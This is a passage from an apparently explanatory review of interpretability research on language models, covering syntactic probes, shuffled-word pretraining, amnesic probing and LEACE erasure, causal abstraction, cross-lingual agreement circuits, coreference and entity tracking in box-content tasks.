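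The comparison also assumes that probe scores mean the same thing in every model, but Wu and colleagues' results for the two sizes of RoBERTa suggest that information can be harder to extract from one model than from another. This would hide a real relationship between probe scores and behaviour. The models also differ in design and training data, and BLiMP scores for BERT-like models are calculated differently, by masking each token in turn.

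Features that make a link hard for a probe to recover may not make the sentence hard for the model. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that probes do worse on links between distant words and on deeply nested links, but that word predictability has little or no effect. Parse trees also aren't always enough to identify the acceptable sentence in a BLiMP pair. For example, rejecting "Rose wasn't boasting Mark" requires the information that *boast* doesn't take an object like *Mark*.

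Agarwal and colleagues' results are good evidence that UUAS should not be used to rank models by grammatical ability, but much weaker evidence about whether any particular model uses a parse tree. All 32 models could use one and still differ on BLiMP for other reasons, and Agarwal and colleagues did not alter the hidden states to test whether the models do.

### Training on shuffled sentences

An earlier experiment avoided comparing very different models by changing only the training text. Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, pre-trained copies of RoBERTa-base on 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia after shuffling the words in each sentence. In one version every word moved, and in another, chunks of four words stayed together. A third version replaced the sentences with words drawn at random from the whole collection, which also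 removed information about which words tend to occur together.

They fine-tuned each model on ordinary sentences for several language tasks, such as detecting paraphrases. They also trained probes to find the word each word depends on, and tested subject-verb agreement without a probe, as Goldberg did.

| Pre-training text | Average loss on tasks | Linear parsing probe | Neural parsing probe | Agreement, Wikipedia sentences |
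|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | – | 66.5% | 87.0% | 91.2% |
| Shuffled in chunks of four | 1.3 points | 66.5% | 85.6% | 66.9% |
| Shuffled word by word | 3.3 points | 57.2% | 79.4% | 59.0% |
| Random words | 18 points | 57.3% | 80.1% | 65.4% |

The second row is the most damaging for probing. Shuffling chunks of four words did not change the linear probe's score, but it lowered accuracy on agreement by 24 points, to not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The probe scores alone would have led anyone to conclude that the normal and chunk-shuffled models had learned the same amount of syntax. Agreement tests do not always distinguish the models, though. On sentences with randomly substituted words, the normal model scored 68.7% and the chunk-shuffled one 69.5%, with large variation between training runs.

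In the last row, a neural probe still reached 80% accuracy on a model that had never been trained on a real sentence, slightly higher than on the model trained on shuffled sentences. Much of that accuracy must come from the probe, which learned from nearly 40,000 parsed sentences with their words in normal order.

Simpler probes had the same problem. On the tasks from Conneau and colleagues, the grammatical number of a sentence's object (singular or plural) was easier to decode from the model trained on sentences shuffled word by word (83.4%) than from the normally trained one (75.9%). Normal training gave clearly better scores on only a few tasks, such as detecting whether two neighbouring words had been swapped (81.8% against 58.4%).

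Sinha and colleagues concluded that RoBERTa's success on language tasks comes largely from learning which words occur together, rather than from rediscovering the classical pipeline of grammatical analysis. This assumes that shuffling removes most of the information about syntax, but it may not. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) used a language model to guess the original order of shuffled sentences. Systems that received the reordered sentences lost little or no accuracy on most language tasks, so the words alone often provide enough information about their order for these tasks. Sinha and colleagues answered that a model can infer only the *likely* order this way, whereas syntax depends on the actual order.

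### Word order survived the shuffling

*Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues, 2022) showed that the shuffled text still contained clues about order. Sinha and colleagues had shuffled whole words before the tokenizer split them into pieces, so the pieces of each word stayed together and in order. A model could learn from these that neighbouring positions are related. Short sentences also often kept some of their original word pairs by chance. Even shuffling the pieces left a faint clue, because some words are more common in short sentences than in long ones.

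To see what the models had learned, Ravishankar and colleagues trained a linear probe to tell which of two words came first in an ordinary sentence. It was right 80.4% of the time with the normal model, 71.8% with the word-by-word shuffled model and 50.2% with a model that had no position labels. This test is less convincing than the clues themselves, because models with position labels receive word order as part of their input. The probe's accuracy may only show that the labels were still readable.

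Their other reply was about the choice of tasks. On two harder tasks, the shuffled model lost only 1.75 points on average, but on the others it lost 8.1. One of these was WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell whom a pronoun refers to in sentences like "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him". Without word order, a reader can't tell who explained the theory to whom. The normal model scored 62.9% and the shuffled one 55.7%, where guessing gives 50%. *Word Order and World Knowledge* (2024) later tested the same models on word analogies, where shuffling again made little difference, and noted that the proposed explanations had not yet been widely confirmed.

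Ravishankar and colleagues also broke down the parsing probe's score by link length. The shuffled model's score was closest to the normal model's on links between neighbouring words and further below it on longer links. Since about half the links in English join neighbours, an average score can stay high even when a model has lost much of what it needs for long-distance agreement.

The reply therefore weakens Sinha and colleagues' claim that word order matters little in pre-training. A shuffled model's decent probe score could partly reflect real information about order. But the reply does not explain the gap between probe scores and behaviour. Even if the chunk-shuffled model learned some syntax, it was still far worse at agreement than a model with the same linear probe score.

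### Probing for grammaticality itself

All these comparisons use the model's probabilities as the measure of what it has learned, and Agarwal and colleagues call tests such as BLiMP the gold standard. But hidden states might distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than the probabilities do. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

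The researchers took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged a copy of each by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring tokens. Deletion, for example, turned "What is his usual food, Nelly?" into "What his , Nelly?". They then trained a linear probe to tell originals from damaged copies, using the hidden state of the last token. The probe never trained on the subtler errors in BLiMP, so success there would mean it had found something more general than the damage it was trained on.

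In Gemma-2-9B, the probe scored the grammatical sentence higher in 88% of BLiMP pairs, compared with 75% for the model's average log probability per token. In OLMo-3-7B the two were almost equal. The probe's advantage was often larger for unpaired sentences. Given a random grammatical sentence and a random ungrammatical one from BLiMP, the Gemma probe ranked them correctly 79% of the time, compared with 58% for probability. Hu and colleagues' account predicts that probability should do badly on such comparisons, because the two sentences convey different messages.

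The probe recovered some kinds of grammatical information much better than others. In Gemma-2-9B, it was 85% accurate on which subjects and objects a verb can take, compared with 65% for probability. For words like *ever* that usually need a negative context, the probe was 91% accurate and probability 71%. The probe did worse than probability on ellipsis, where a sentence leaves out words, with 74% accuracy compared with 82%. Probes trained only on English also generally beat probability in six other languages when the sentences were not in pairs, but probability was better on Dutch minimal pairs.

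The probe seems to do more than detect strange sentences. It did worse than sentence probability at distinguishing plausible sentences, such as "The actor won the award", from implausible ones, such as "The actor won the battle", and its scores correlated only weakly or moderately with probability. The probability of the least expected word would have been a stronger baseline, since averaging over the sentence can hide one very unlikely word.

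Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, reached similar conclusions with an even simpler probe. It averages the hidden states of grammatical sentences ($\mu^1$) and of ungrammatical ones ($\mu^0$), and measures how far a new sentence lies along the difference:

$$\theta=\mu^1-\mu^0,\qquad p(\text{grammatical})=\sigma(\theta^\top x)$$

where $x$ is the new sentence's hidden state after subtracting an average for its token. With so little to adjust, the probe has little room to memorise. Li and Kim built it from example sentences in linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested it on BLiMP in 25 models. It did clearly better than a probe with scrambled labels on 13% of the BLiMP sets in the smallest model, which has 14 million parameters, and on 94% in the largest, which has 14 billion. On minimal pairs, it trailed probability by up to 13.4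 points in small models and beat it by up to 6.9 in larger ones.

Li and Kim also built probes from improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, to separate grammar from probability. A probe that tracked probability should then have failed, but accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model. Probes for grammar separated it less completely from other kinds of oddness, succeeding on 11% of tests of properties such as plausibility and truth, compared with 56% of tests of grammar.

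A direction found with one type of error often worked for others. Leaving out tests on the type of error used to find the direction lowered the success rate by only 2 to 4 points on average. This suggests that larger models encode grammaticality in a partly unified way. The encoding is only partly unified because probes were still 7 to 14 points more accurate on the type of error they were built from, and even in the five best models, successful probes labelled only about two-thirds of individual English sentences correctly.

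Both studies restore some value to probing because their probes, unlike parsing probes, had to detect errors they were not trained on. A high score on ordinary parse trees may show only that the probe learned to parse. But if a probe trained on randomly damaged sentences can detect a misplaced *ever*, it must be using a distinction already present in the model's hidden states.

When a probe predicts grammaticality more accurately than the model's own probabilities do, it detects information that those probabilities do not fully reflect. This does not make the probe a better guide to the model's behaviour. Li and Kim leave open whether the direction they found is causally connected to the model's representation of sentence structure.

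## Removing or changing what a probe finds

Altering a hidden state gives stronger evidence of what a model uses than a probe score does. If changing the encoding of grammatical number changes the verb form the model predicts, something later in the model must be using that encoding.

This reasoning assumes that the edit changes the intended property and little else, that the model responds to the edited state much as it does to ordinary ones, and that the researchers have correctly guessed how the model encodes the property.

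### Erasing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested what BERT uses by making it "forget" one property at a time. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property from hidden states, then removed the direction that the classifier relied on. If $w$ is that direction, scaled to length 1, the new hidden state is

$$h' = h-(w^\top h)\,w$$

Suppose each hidden state had two numbers and the classifier separated nouns from verbs along $w = (0.6, 0.8)$. A noun at (1, 3) scores 3 and a verb at (1, −2) scores −1. Subtracting $3w$ from the noun gives (−0.8, 0.6), and adding $w$ to the verb gives (1.6, −1.2). Both now score 0, so this classifier can't distinguish them.

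The two words are still in different places, though, so a new classifier might find another direction that separates nouns from verbs. Elazar and colleagues therefore trained a new classifier on the projected states, removed its directions too, and repeated this until a linear classifier did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. In the two-number example, a second projection would move both words to (0, 0), which would also erase everything else about them.

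BERT has 768 dimensions, so removing one does less damage, but each round removes one direction for every possible label, and some other information is probably lost too. As a control, Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions. They also supplied the correct labels after the erasure and retrained the word-prediction step, to see whether the missing labels explained the drop in performance.

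The table shows how often BERT predicted the right word after each property was erased from its last layer. Without erasure, BERT was right about 94% of the time, because the word was visible in the input in this version of the test.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before erasure | Word prediction after erasure | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
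| Fine parts of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse parts of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes found the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, yet erasing this information did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from erasure (p = 0.871). This is a weak test, because with only six properties the correlation would have had to be about 0.9 to be significant. The result for phrase starts is better evidence that a property can be easy to decode without being important for the output.

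Even that result applies only to the last layer. When the words were masked, erasing phrase boundaries from the middle layers reduced performance somewhat, so BERT may use this information there but no longer use it by the last layer.

The errors suggest that erasing parts of speech worked roughly as intended. BERT's accuracy at predicting masked words fell from 78% to 4% for conjunctions and from 82% to 17% for determiners such as *the*, but only from 43% to 34% for nouns. You would expect a larger loss for conjunctions, because knowing the part of speech leaves only a few candidates for a missing conjunction but thousands for a missing noun. In some sentences, BERT replaced *and*, *of* and *a* with *rotate*, *say* and *final*.

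Probes also had not always located a property in the layers where it mattered most. Tenney and colleagues had associated parts of speech with BERT's early layers, but when the words were visible, erasing coarse part-of-speech information reduced accuracy most at layer 11, by 41 percentage points.

### Removing too much and too little

The result for dependency labels is hard to interpret because erasing them left so little of the hidden state. Supplying the correct labels afterwards restored accuracy to only 74%, compared with at least 92% for every other property. In the version with masked words, the procedure went through 820 directions, more than the number of dimensions in BERT's hidden states. Targeted and random removal both left accuracy at 4.7%.

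*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the visible-word experiments and added two methods that remove fewer directions. Mean projection removes one direction per label, which runs from the average hidden state of all other words to the average for words with that label. LEACE removes as few directions and is mathematically guaranteed to leave no linear information about the property.

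| Property | Original method | Random removal, same number of directions | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 86.8% |
| Fine parts of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 71.0% |
| Coarse parts of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 90.2% |

With the original method, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so the experiment provided no evidence that BERT uses them. With the gentler methods, random removal left accuracy at about 94% every time, and targeted removal still lowered it, though by less than before. BERT seems to use dependency labels when it predicts words, but removing them lowers accuracy by 7 to 15 points rather than 85. Fine-grained parts of speech now matter more than dependency labels, the reverse of the original order. Elazar and colleagues had warned against ranking properties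 by their method, because it removed a different number of directions for each.

The original method can also remove too little. *LEACE* (2023) reports that after 20 rounds had removed 360 dimensions, a linear classifier could still identify parts of speech more accurately than by always guessing the most common one.

Even a perfect linear erasure may leave the property in some other form. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words unmasked, probes on later layers recovered most of the information, scoring only 6 to 13 points below their normal accuracy. The later layers had apparently made it linearly decodable again. So the model may still be using a property even if erasing it has no effect on the output.

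### Moving a verb into a relative clause

Changing a property allows a more specific prediction than erasing it. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) studied sentences like "The skater the officers love is happy". The verb *is* has to agree with *skater* because it lies outside the relative clause "the officers love". If BERT uses the boundaries of the clause to choose the verb, making it represent the position of *is* as inside the clause should push it towards *are*.

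Ravfogel and colleagues found eight directions that separate words inside relative clauses from words outside them. They used only past-tense sentences for this, in which almost no verb shows number, so that the directions would not encode number by accident. They then masked the verb in each test sentence and replaced its hidden state $h$ with one of

$$h^{\pm}=h^{N}\pm\alpha\sum_{j=1}^{8}|\lambda_j|\,w_j$$

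where $h^N$ is the part of the hidden state that the eight directions leave untouched, $\lambda_j$ is the original coordinate along direction $w_j$, and $\alpha$ was 4. The plus sign puts the verb on the "inside" of every direction and the minus sign puts it on the "outside".

BERT-base normally gave the wrong verb form a probability of about 8%. Editing the verb's representation at layer 7 to place it "inside" the relative clause raised this by 14 percentage points. Moving it further "outside" lowered the probability by at most 2 points, but it was already low. In sentences that BERT had originally got wrong, the "outside" edit lowered the probability of an error by up to 16 points. The edits had no significant effect on sentences in which both nouns had the same number, or on sentences without a relative clause. Edits along random directions had small effects that did not match the predictions.

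The edits worked as predicted only in the middle layers, although probes could detect the clause boundaries at every layer. The effect was also modest, since BERT still gave the correct verb a higher probability most of the time. By comparison, Hao and Linzen's edit to the encoding of number itself made BERT predict the wrong form in 85% of cases. BERT may have other ways to identify the subject, or the eight directions may capture only part of how it encodes the boundary.

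The experiment also tested whether BERT has a single concept of a relative clause. English has several types, such as "the conspiracy that the employee welcomed" and "the employee that welcomed the conspiracy". Edits along directions found with one type also changed BERT's verb predictions in sentences with other types, but less than in sentences with the same type. Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that BERT's encoding is partly shared between types and partly specific to each. The shared encoding did not seem to extend to embedded clauses in general, because the edits had no significant effect on sentences like "The bankers knew the officer is nice".

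### One direction for two languages

A stricter test of a unified encoding is to find a direction in one language and use it in another. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) did this with Gemma 2B, a GPT-like model from Google, in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*. They began with activation patching, which means running the model on two sentences and copying one component's output from the first run into the second. One sentence had a singular subject and the other a plural one, so copying the output of a component that carries number should change the verb.

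In English, one attention head in layer 13 had the largest effect. Its outputs for singular and plural subjects separated along a single direction. A neuron in the same layer's feed-forward network, which processes each position separately, responded to this signal. Positive values of the neuron promoted words like *are* and *were*, and negative values promoted words like *is* and *has*.

The same head was the most important one in Spanish. Ferrando and Costa-jussà then added the English direction to the head's output while the model processed Spanish sentences. Verbs that should have been singular became plural, and subtracting the direction had the opposite effect. The edit was quite precise, since the other words that the model considered likely mostly stayed the same. They found a similar head in two other Gemma models. They repeated the Spanish edit in one of these, Gemma 2 2B, where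 the edit fully reversed the prediction only for plural subjects.

This is among the best evidence for a unified encoding in a standard transformer. However, it comes from one family of models, two related languages and a few very common verbs. Like Schiffman's axis, it concerns only the grammatical number of an upcoming verb.

In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) extended the patching method to 29 languages and five model families. For each language, they measured how much each attention head contributed to choosing the right verb ending, and compared the results across languages. The important heads were more similar between two languages with verb agreement than between one with agreement and one without. English has little agreement, but its important heads were more like those of languages with agreement when the subject was third-person singular,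 where English verbs take an "-s". The similarity therefore seems to depend on the grammatical task as well as the language.

Gidi and colleagues' prompts asked the model to conjugate a verb, so the results may not hold for ordinary sentences. The study also did not move a direction from one language to another, so two languages could still use the same head with different encodings. Low overlap between languages would be equally hard to interpret. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracted the sets of connections that five models use for agreement, with nouns from different frequency bands. Sets from different bands differed about as much as sets from repeated samples of the same band. Some of the difference between two languages could likewise come from the search method.

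### Grammatical features in 23 languages

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for shared encodings of grammatical concepts, including number, gender and tense. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state down into a small number of active "features", each with its own direction. They studied Aya-23-8B, trained to support 23 languages, and Llama-3-8B, trained mostly on English text.

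For each concept and language, they trained a probe and listed the 32 features that influenced it most. Up to half of these features were shared across languages, and one was among the most influential for grammatical gender in all 15 languages that have it. The overlap was about the same in both models, so a model does not seem to need a balanced mix of languages in its training data to develop shared features.

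When Brinkmann and colleagues removed every feature shared by at least two languages, the average accuracy of the probes on Llama fell to 61%. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64%, so that quarter accounted for most of the drop. But this test measured the accuracy of the probes, and the researchers had chosen the features for their influence on those same probes. Some features with a large effect on a probe seemed to have little effect on the model's text.

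Brinkmann and colleagues ran a better test using translation. They changed one feature while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish, and checked whether the translation changed to match, for example from present to past tense. Changing a single feature was often enough to change the intended concept, though not in every case, and it rarely changed the others.

The features were less cleanly separated than this suggests. On average, two different grammatical values had 14% of their shared features in common, but "masculine" and "singular" had 41%. This overlap may reflect the languages themselves, since words like the French *il* are both masculine and singular. It therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the concepts are poorly organised.

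### Separating syntax from meaning

The same kind of projection can test whether larger parts of language, such as syntax and meaning, are separate. Acevedo and colleagues compared sentences by their neighbours, and also measured how removing DeepSeek-V3's syntax and meaning vectors affected two other tests. In one, a linear probe identified a sentence's sequence of parts of speech. The other checked whether a sentence's paraphrase was among the three closest candidates.

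| Vector removed | Parts of speech identified | Paraphrase in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 85% |
| Meaning | 85% | 66% |
| Syntax | 10% | 90% |

The separation looks almost complete. Removing syntax had made paraphrases less similar in the neighbour comparison, but here it made them slightly easier to find. This may be because a sentence and its paraphrase usually differ in syntax, so removing it leaves them with more in common. The table reports only the best layer for each test, which could hide damage in other layers.

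The two vectors together account for at most about 40% of the squared length of the hidden states in the central layers, so this comparison leaves out much of what DeepSeek-V3 encodes about a sentence. Like the neighbour comparison, these tests did not measure the model's output.

### Hidden states the model never produces

An edit can create a hidden state that no sentence would produce. Erasure moves nouns and verbs to the same neutral point, where ordinary words may never lie. Ravfogel and colleagues multiplied the coordinates by four, and Brinkmann and colleagues usually had to set features higher than any value they had observed. Extreme values sometimes made the model repeat itself or write nonsense. The model's response to such a state may reveal little about how it handles normal text.

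Activation patching reduces this problem because the copied values come from a real sentence, although they may still combine unnaturally with the rest of the second sentence. Testing a specific prediction, as Ravfogel and colleagues did, also helps, because general disruption to BERT would probably have caused errors in all kinds of sentences.

### Can any network match any algorithm?

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, raised a more fundamental objection. They examined causal abstraction, a framework for deciding whether a network implements a particular algorithm. For example, a network should continue the prompt "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". A simple algorithm stores one variable, the order in which the names appear, and uses it to choose between them.

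To test whether a network works this way, researchers look for a reversible map $\phi$ that rewrites a hidden state as two parts, $\phi(h)=(u,v)$, where $u$ stands for the variable and $v$ for everything else. They take $u$ from one prompt and $v$ from another, and convert the result back into a hidden state:

$$h'=\phi^{-1}(u_{\text{source}},\,v_{\text{base}})$$

The test succeeds if the network's answer now matches what the algorithm would give after the same swap. When $\phi$ is a rotation, the network's swap replaces the coordinates along certain directions, much like the other edits in this section.

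Sutter and colleagues proved that if $\phi$ can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild conditions a perfect match exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that solves it. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are, and different inputs must never produce the same hidden state. Every layer must be able to lead to every possible answer, and the network must have enough parts to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.

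The proof works because each hidden state corresponds to only one input. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore determine the input from the hidden state, compute the algorithm's answer and return a hidden state that makes the network output that answer. The researcher then attributes to the network a computation that the map performs. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks exposed a similar problem with powerful probes.

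The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, but the experiments also succeeded with networks that can't. With a complicated map, Sutter and colleagues matched the name-order algorithm to Pythia language models too small to solve the task. They also got a 100% match with models whose weights were still random, so a match found this way is no evidence of what a network has learned.

Restricting $\phi$ to linear maps largely solves this problem. In the largest Pythia model tested, with 410 million parameters, linear maps came close to a perfect match only after full training, and their success roughly followed the model's own ability. But the maps sometimes did better than the model, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

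Linear interventions assume that networks encode concepts linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends this assumption to some extent, noting that nobody has found a variable with a non-linear encoding that causally affects a pre-trained large language model's output. But most researchers have searched with linear methods, which weakens this support. Small recurrent networks can learn clearly non-linear encodings, so linearity does not hold for all neural networks. If a transformer encoded a concept non-linearly, a linear intervention could miss it and make the model look less organised than it is.

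Testing the map on new cases is another safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their complicated map no longer worked, which suggests it had relied on the particular names. Ferrando and Costa-jussà's direction passed a harder version of this test. They found it using only English sentences, and it still changed the verbs in Spanish.

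## Coreference and keeping track of entities

A model meets singular and plural words constantly in training, but many of the people and things in a text exist only in that text. In "Ana bought a boat from a retired dentist. She paid him in cash", the training data doesn't determine who *him* refers to. If a model has a unified representation of the dentist, it has to build it as it reads and reuse it for *a retired dentist*, *him* and every later expression for the same man. Linguists call these expressions mentions, and the earlier mention that a pronoun refers back to is its antecedent.

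### Matching pronouns to antecedents

In edge probing, a probe classifies one or two stretches of text. For coreference, it decides whether two mentions refer to the same entity, as *Disney* and *it* do in "The important thing about Disney is that it is a global brand". Tenney and colleagues' probe scored 91.4 with BERT-large's hidden states on OntoNotes, a large annotated collection of news, web text and other material. It scored 75.7 with word embeddings alone. The hidden states therefore closed 65% of the gap between the embeddings' score and a perfect 100, a larger share than for phrase types or named entities.

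The embeddings probably did well because many pairs are easy. Two mentions of *Disney* usually refer to the same company, and *he* and *she* rarely refer to the same person. Tenney and colleagues also used harder sentences, such as "Characters entertain audiences because they want people to be happy", where *they* could grammatically refer to either the characters or the audiences. BERT-base scored 54.9 on these sentences, and its embeddings scored 54.3. BERT-large beat its embeddings by more, 61.4 to 53.0, but its margin of error was about 6 points and its score varied from the mid-50s to the high 60s between runs.

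Clark and colleagues looked for coreference in BERT's attention. For each mention with an antecedent, they checked whether an attention head gave the most weight to the main word of a correct antecedent. The table compares the best head, in layer 5, with three simple rules.

| Method | All mentions | Pronouns | Names | Other noun phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest mention | 27% | 29% | 29% | 19% |
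| Nearest mention with the same main word | 52% | 47% | 67% | 40% |
| Four-step rules | 69% | 70% | 77% | 60% |
| BERT's best head | 65% | 64% | 73% | 58% |

The four-step system looks for an identical phrase, then for the same main word, then for a mention that agrees in number, gender and person, and finally accepts any other mention. BERT's attention head came close to it, scoring 65% without any training on coreference. The head did particularly well on ordinary noun phrases, perhaps because it can match synonyms. But the four-step system scored higher in every category without a lasting representation of any entity, so the head could have reached 65% without one too.

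Other work on attention suggests that it favours the correct antecedent, though perhaps only weakly. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes a study in which BERT's attention did this for reflexive pronouns, such as *himself*. Rogers and colleagues report that attention weights between words that should be related were close to uniform, although distracting words had some effect on them.

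Sorodoc, Gulordava and Boleda (2020), in *Probing for Referential Information in Language Models*, tried to separate grammar from reference. They compared an LSTM with Transformer-XL, a 151-million-parameter transformer trained on the same Wikipedia text. Their probe had to find a pronoun's antecedent among the 60 tokens before it. It passed each hidden state $h$ through the same learned function and compared the results:

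$$o=\text{ReLU}(Wh+b),\qquad p_i=\frac{e^{\,o_i\cdot o_t}}{\sum_j e^{\,o_j\cdot o_t}}$$

Here $o_t$ belongs to the pronoun, $o_i$ to a candidate, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The probe was right 75.9% of the time with the transformer and 64.8% with the LSTM. A rule that picks the nearest copy of the same pronoun scored 61.3%.

Much of the transformer's advantage came from grammar. When the probe chose a noun as the antecedent of a singular pronoun, the noun was singular 98.7% of the time. Accuracy was 81.8% when no nearby pronoun referred to anyone else, but fell to 49.1% when the same pronoun also referred to someone else, as when *he* stands for two different men. Picking one of the nearby pronouns at random would have scored 20.3% in those cases, so the hidden states contained some information about which person each pronoun referred to.

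A second probe compared the hidden states of pronouns across a whole document. At any given distance, two uses of *she* had more similar hidden states when they referred to the same woman than when they referred to different women. But similarity fell so quickly with distance that nearby mentions of different women were more similar than distant mentions of the same one. A lasting representation of a person should not fade like this. However, Sorodoc and colleagues used only the last layer, which is the most specialised for predicting the next word. A middle layer may have preserved more information about the person.

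### What a coreference score measures

All these scores except the one for ambiguous pronouns come from OntoNotes or a benchmark derived from it. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, argues that this makes them hard to generalise. Datasets define coreference differently, for example in how they treat expressions that could be generic. In "Whales are mammals. They breathe air", it is debatable whether *whales* and *they* refer to particular things. The ranking of systems also varies from one benchmark to another.

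In their coreference probe, Tenney and colleagues counted every pair of mentions that OntoNotes did not link as a negative example. A model that organised entities sensibly, but by a different definition from OntoNotes's, would have lowered the probe's score.

Porada finds that language models outperform older systems on standard benchmarks, at least for certain domains and types of coreference, but often fail after small changes that would not trouble a person. In one test, models judged the plausibility of events, which often determines what a pronoun refers to. Their judgements were inconsistent when more general or more specific words replaced the original ones. These models were from the RoBERTa generation, so the test is weak evidence about current models.

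A model can also link mentions well and still be wrong about which things exist. After "Ana doesn't own a dog", there is no dog for a later sentence to describe. *When a sentence does not introduce a discourse entity* (2022) reports that transformers sometimes refer to such nonexistent entities anyway. You would expect this error if a model relied partly on which nouns had appeared, without accounting for how the sentence used them.

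### What is in Box 1?

Pronoun tests rarely require a model to update anything. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a task that does. A prompt describes the contents of seven boxes and then lists some changes. Suppose Box 0 starts with an apple, Box 1 with a peach, and Box 2 with a clock and a jar. Someone puts a watch into Box 1, removes the jar from Box 2 and moves the apple to Box 1. The prompt ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the model should list the peach, the watch and the apple.

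A model could keep a running record of what every box contains, or it could gather the relevant information only once a box is queried. To find out which, Tang and colleagues trained linear probes on the hidden state of the final *the*. For each of 100 possible objects, an "all-box" probe predicted which box held the object, if any, and a "queried-box" probe predicted only whether the object was in the box being queried. The accuracies below cover only objects mentioned in the prompt, because "not present" is nearly always right for the others.

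In CodeLlama-13B, an open model trained on code, the all-box probes stayed below 0.3, where chance is about 0.12. The queried-box probes reached nearly 0.9, where chance is 0.5. Because the chance levels differ, a fairer comparison is how far each probe got from guessing to perfection:

$$\frac{0.3-0.12}{1-0.12}\approx 0.2,\qquad \frac{0.9-0.5}{1-0.5}=0.8$$

Probes could also detect which objects the prompt had mentioned. So the hidden state contained information about the objects, but this information was not organised by box.

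Tang and colleagues found that probes did no better at the full stop after the last change than at the final *the*, even though at the full stop the question had not yet singled out one box and made the others irrelevant. Probes also could not find a box's updated contents in the phrase that described the change. The earlier contents of the queried box were not easier to decode from earlier layers, which suggests that the model collected the relevant facts in parallel rather than replaying the changes at the end. All these probes were linear, so they could have missed a record in some other form.

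After "Remove the jar from Box 2", probes could decode the jar's removal at two places, the word *jar* and the box number. Tang and colleagues erased this information from each in turn. Erasing it from *jar* made the model include the jar in its answer again, but erasing it from the box number had no effect. The tag that the model uses therefore means roughly "don't mention the jar", whichever box the question is about.

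When an object is added, however, erasing the information from the box number could make the model leave out the new object and still list the old ones. The model attaches additions mainly to the box and removals to the object, although the two ought to be opposite changes to one record of the box's contents.

The original test could not reveal this because no two boxes contained the same kind of object, so suppressing a removed object everywhere always gave the right answer. Tang and colleagues worked out where a global tag should fail and wrote 300 prompts for each case. The last two columns show how often each model wrongly left out the object.

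| Change | Question | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, but the instruction removes it from Box 0 | Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 both have a pill, and the one in Box 0 is removed | Box 3 | 56% | 27% |
| The peach is removed from Box 1 and then put into Box 0 | Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

The hat is the least convincing case, since a person might assume that the instruction named the wrong box and take the hat out of Box 3. That explanation doesn't work for the pill. Erasing the tag at a single layer corrected 66% of CodeLlama's errors with the hat, 73% with the pill and 24% with the peach. To get the peach right, the model has to put two changes in the right order, and erasing a tag can't do that. The larger model nearly always got the peach right, so it must have some way to account for order.

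### Finding things by their place in the text

If a model has no updated record, it needs a way to find the right fact when the question arrives. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied this with swaps. Suppose Boxes R, S and T contain a rabbit, a sock and a toy, and someone swaps the contents of R and S. The three pairs have the positions 0, 1 and 2. Instead of rewriting the pairs, the model could leave them alone and apply a rule to the positions when it answers:

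$$\rho(0)=1,\qquad \rho(1)=0,\qquad \rho(2)=2$$

A question about Box R starts at position 0. The rule changes this to 1, and the object at position 1 is the sock.

Oh and Demberg found evidence for this second account by copying hidden states between prompts in Gemma 2 9B. Information about the sock travelled to the answer directly from the sock's first mention in the prompt. If the model had rewritten the pairs after the swap, that information should have passed through the updated box. Copying hidden states just before the answer also had a stronger effect than copying them at the end of the swap sentence.

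They then copied only the attention weights of one group of heads from a prompt whose answer was at position 0. This raised the model's raw score for *rabbit*, the object at position 0 in the original prompt, by 6.79. As a control, they took the weights from a prompt with different objects but the same positions, and the score of the new object, *egg*, rose by only 0.26. These heads therefore carry something like an address, and the model retrieves whichever object is at that position.

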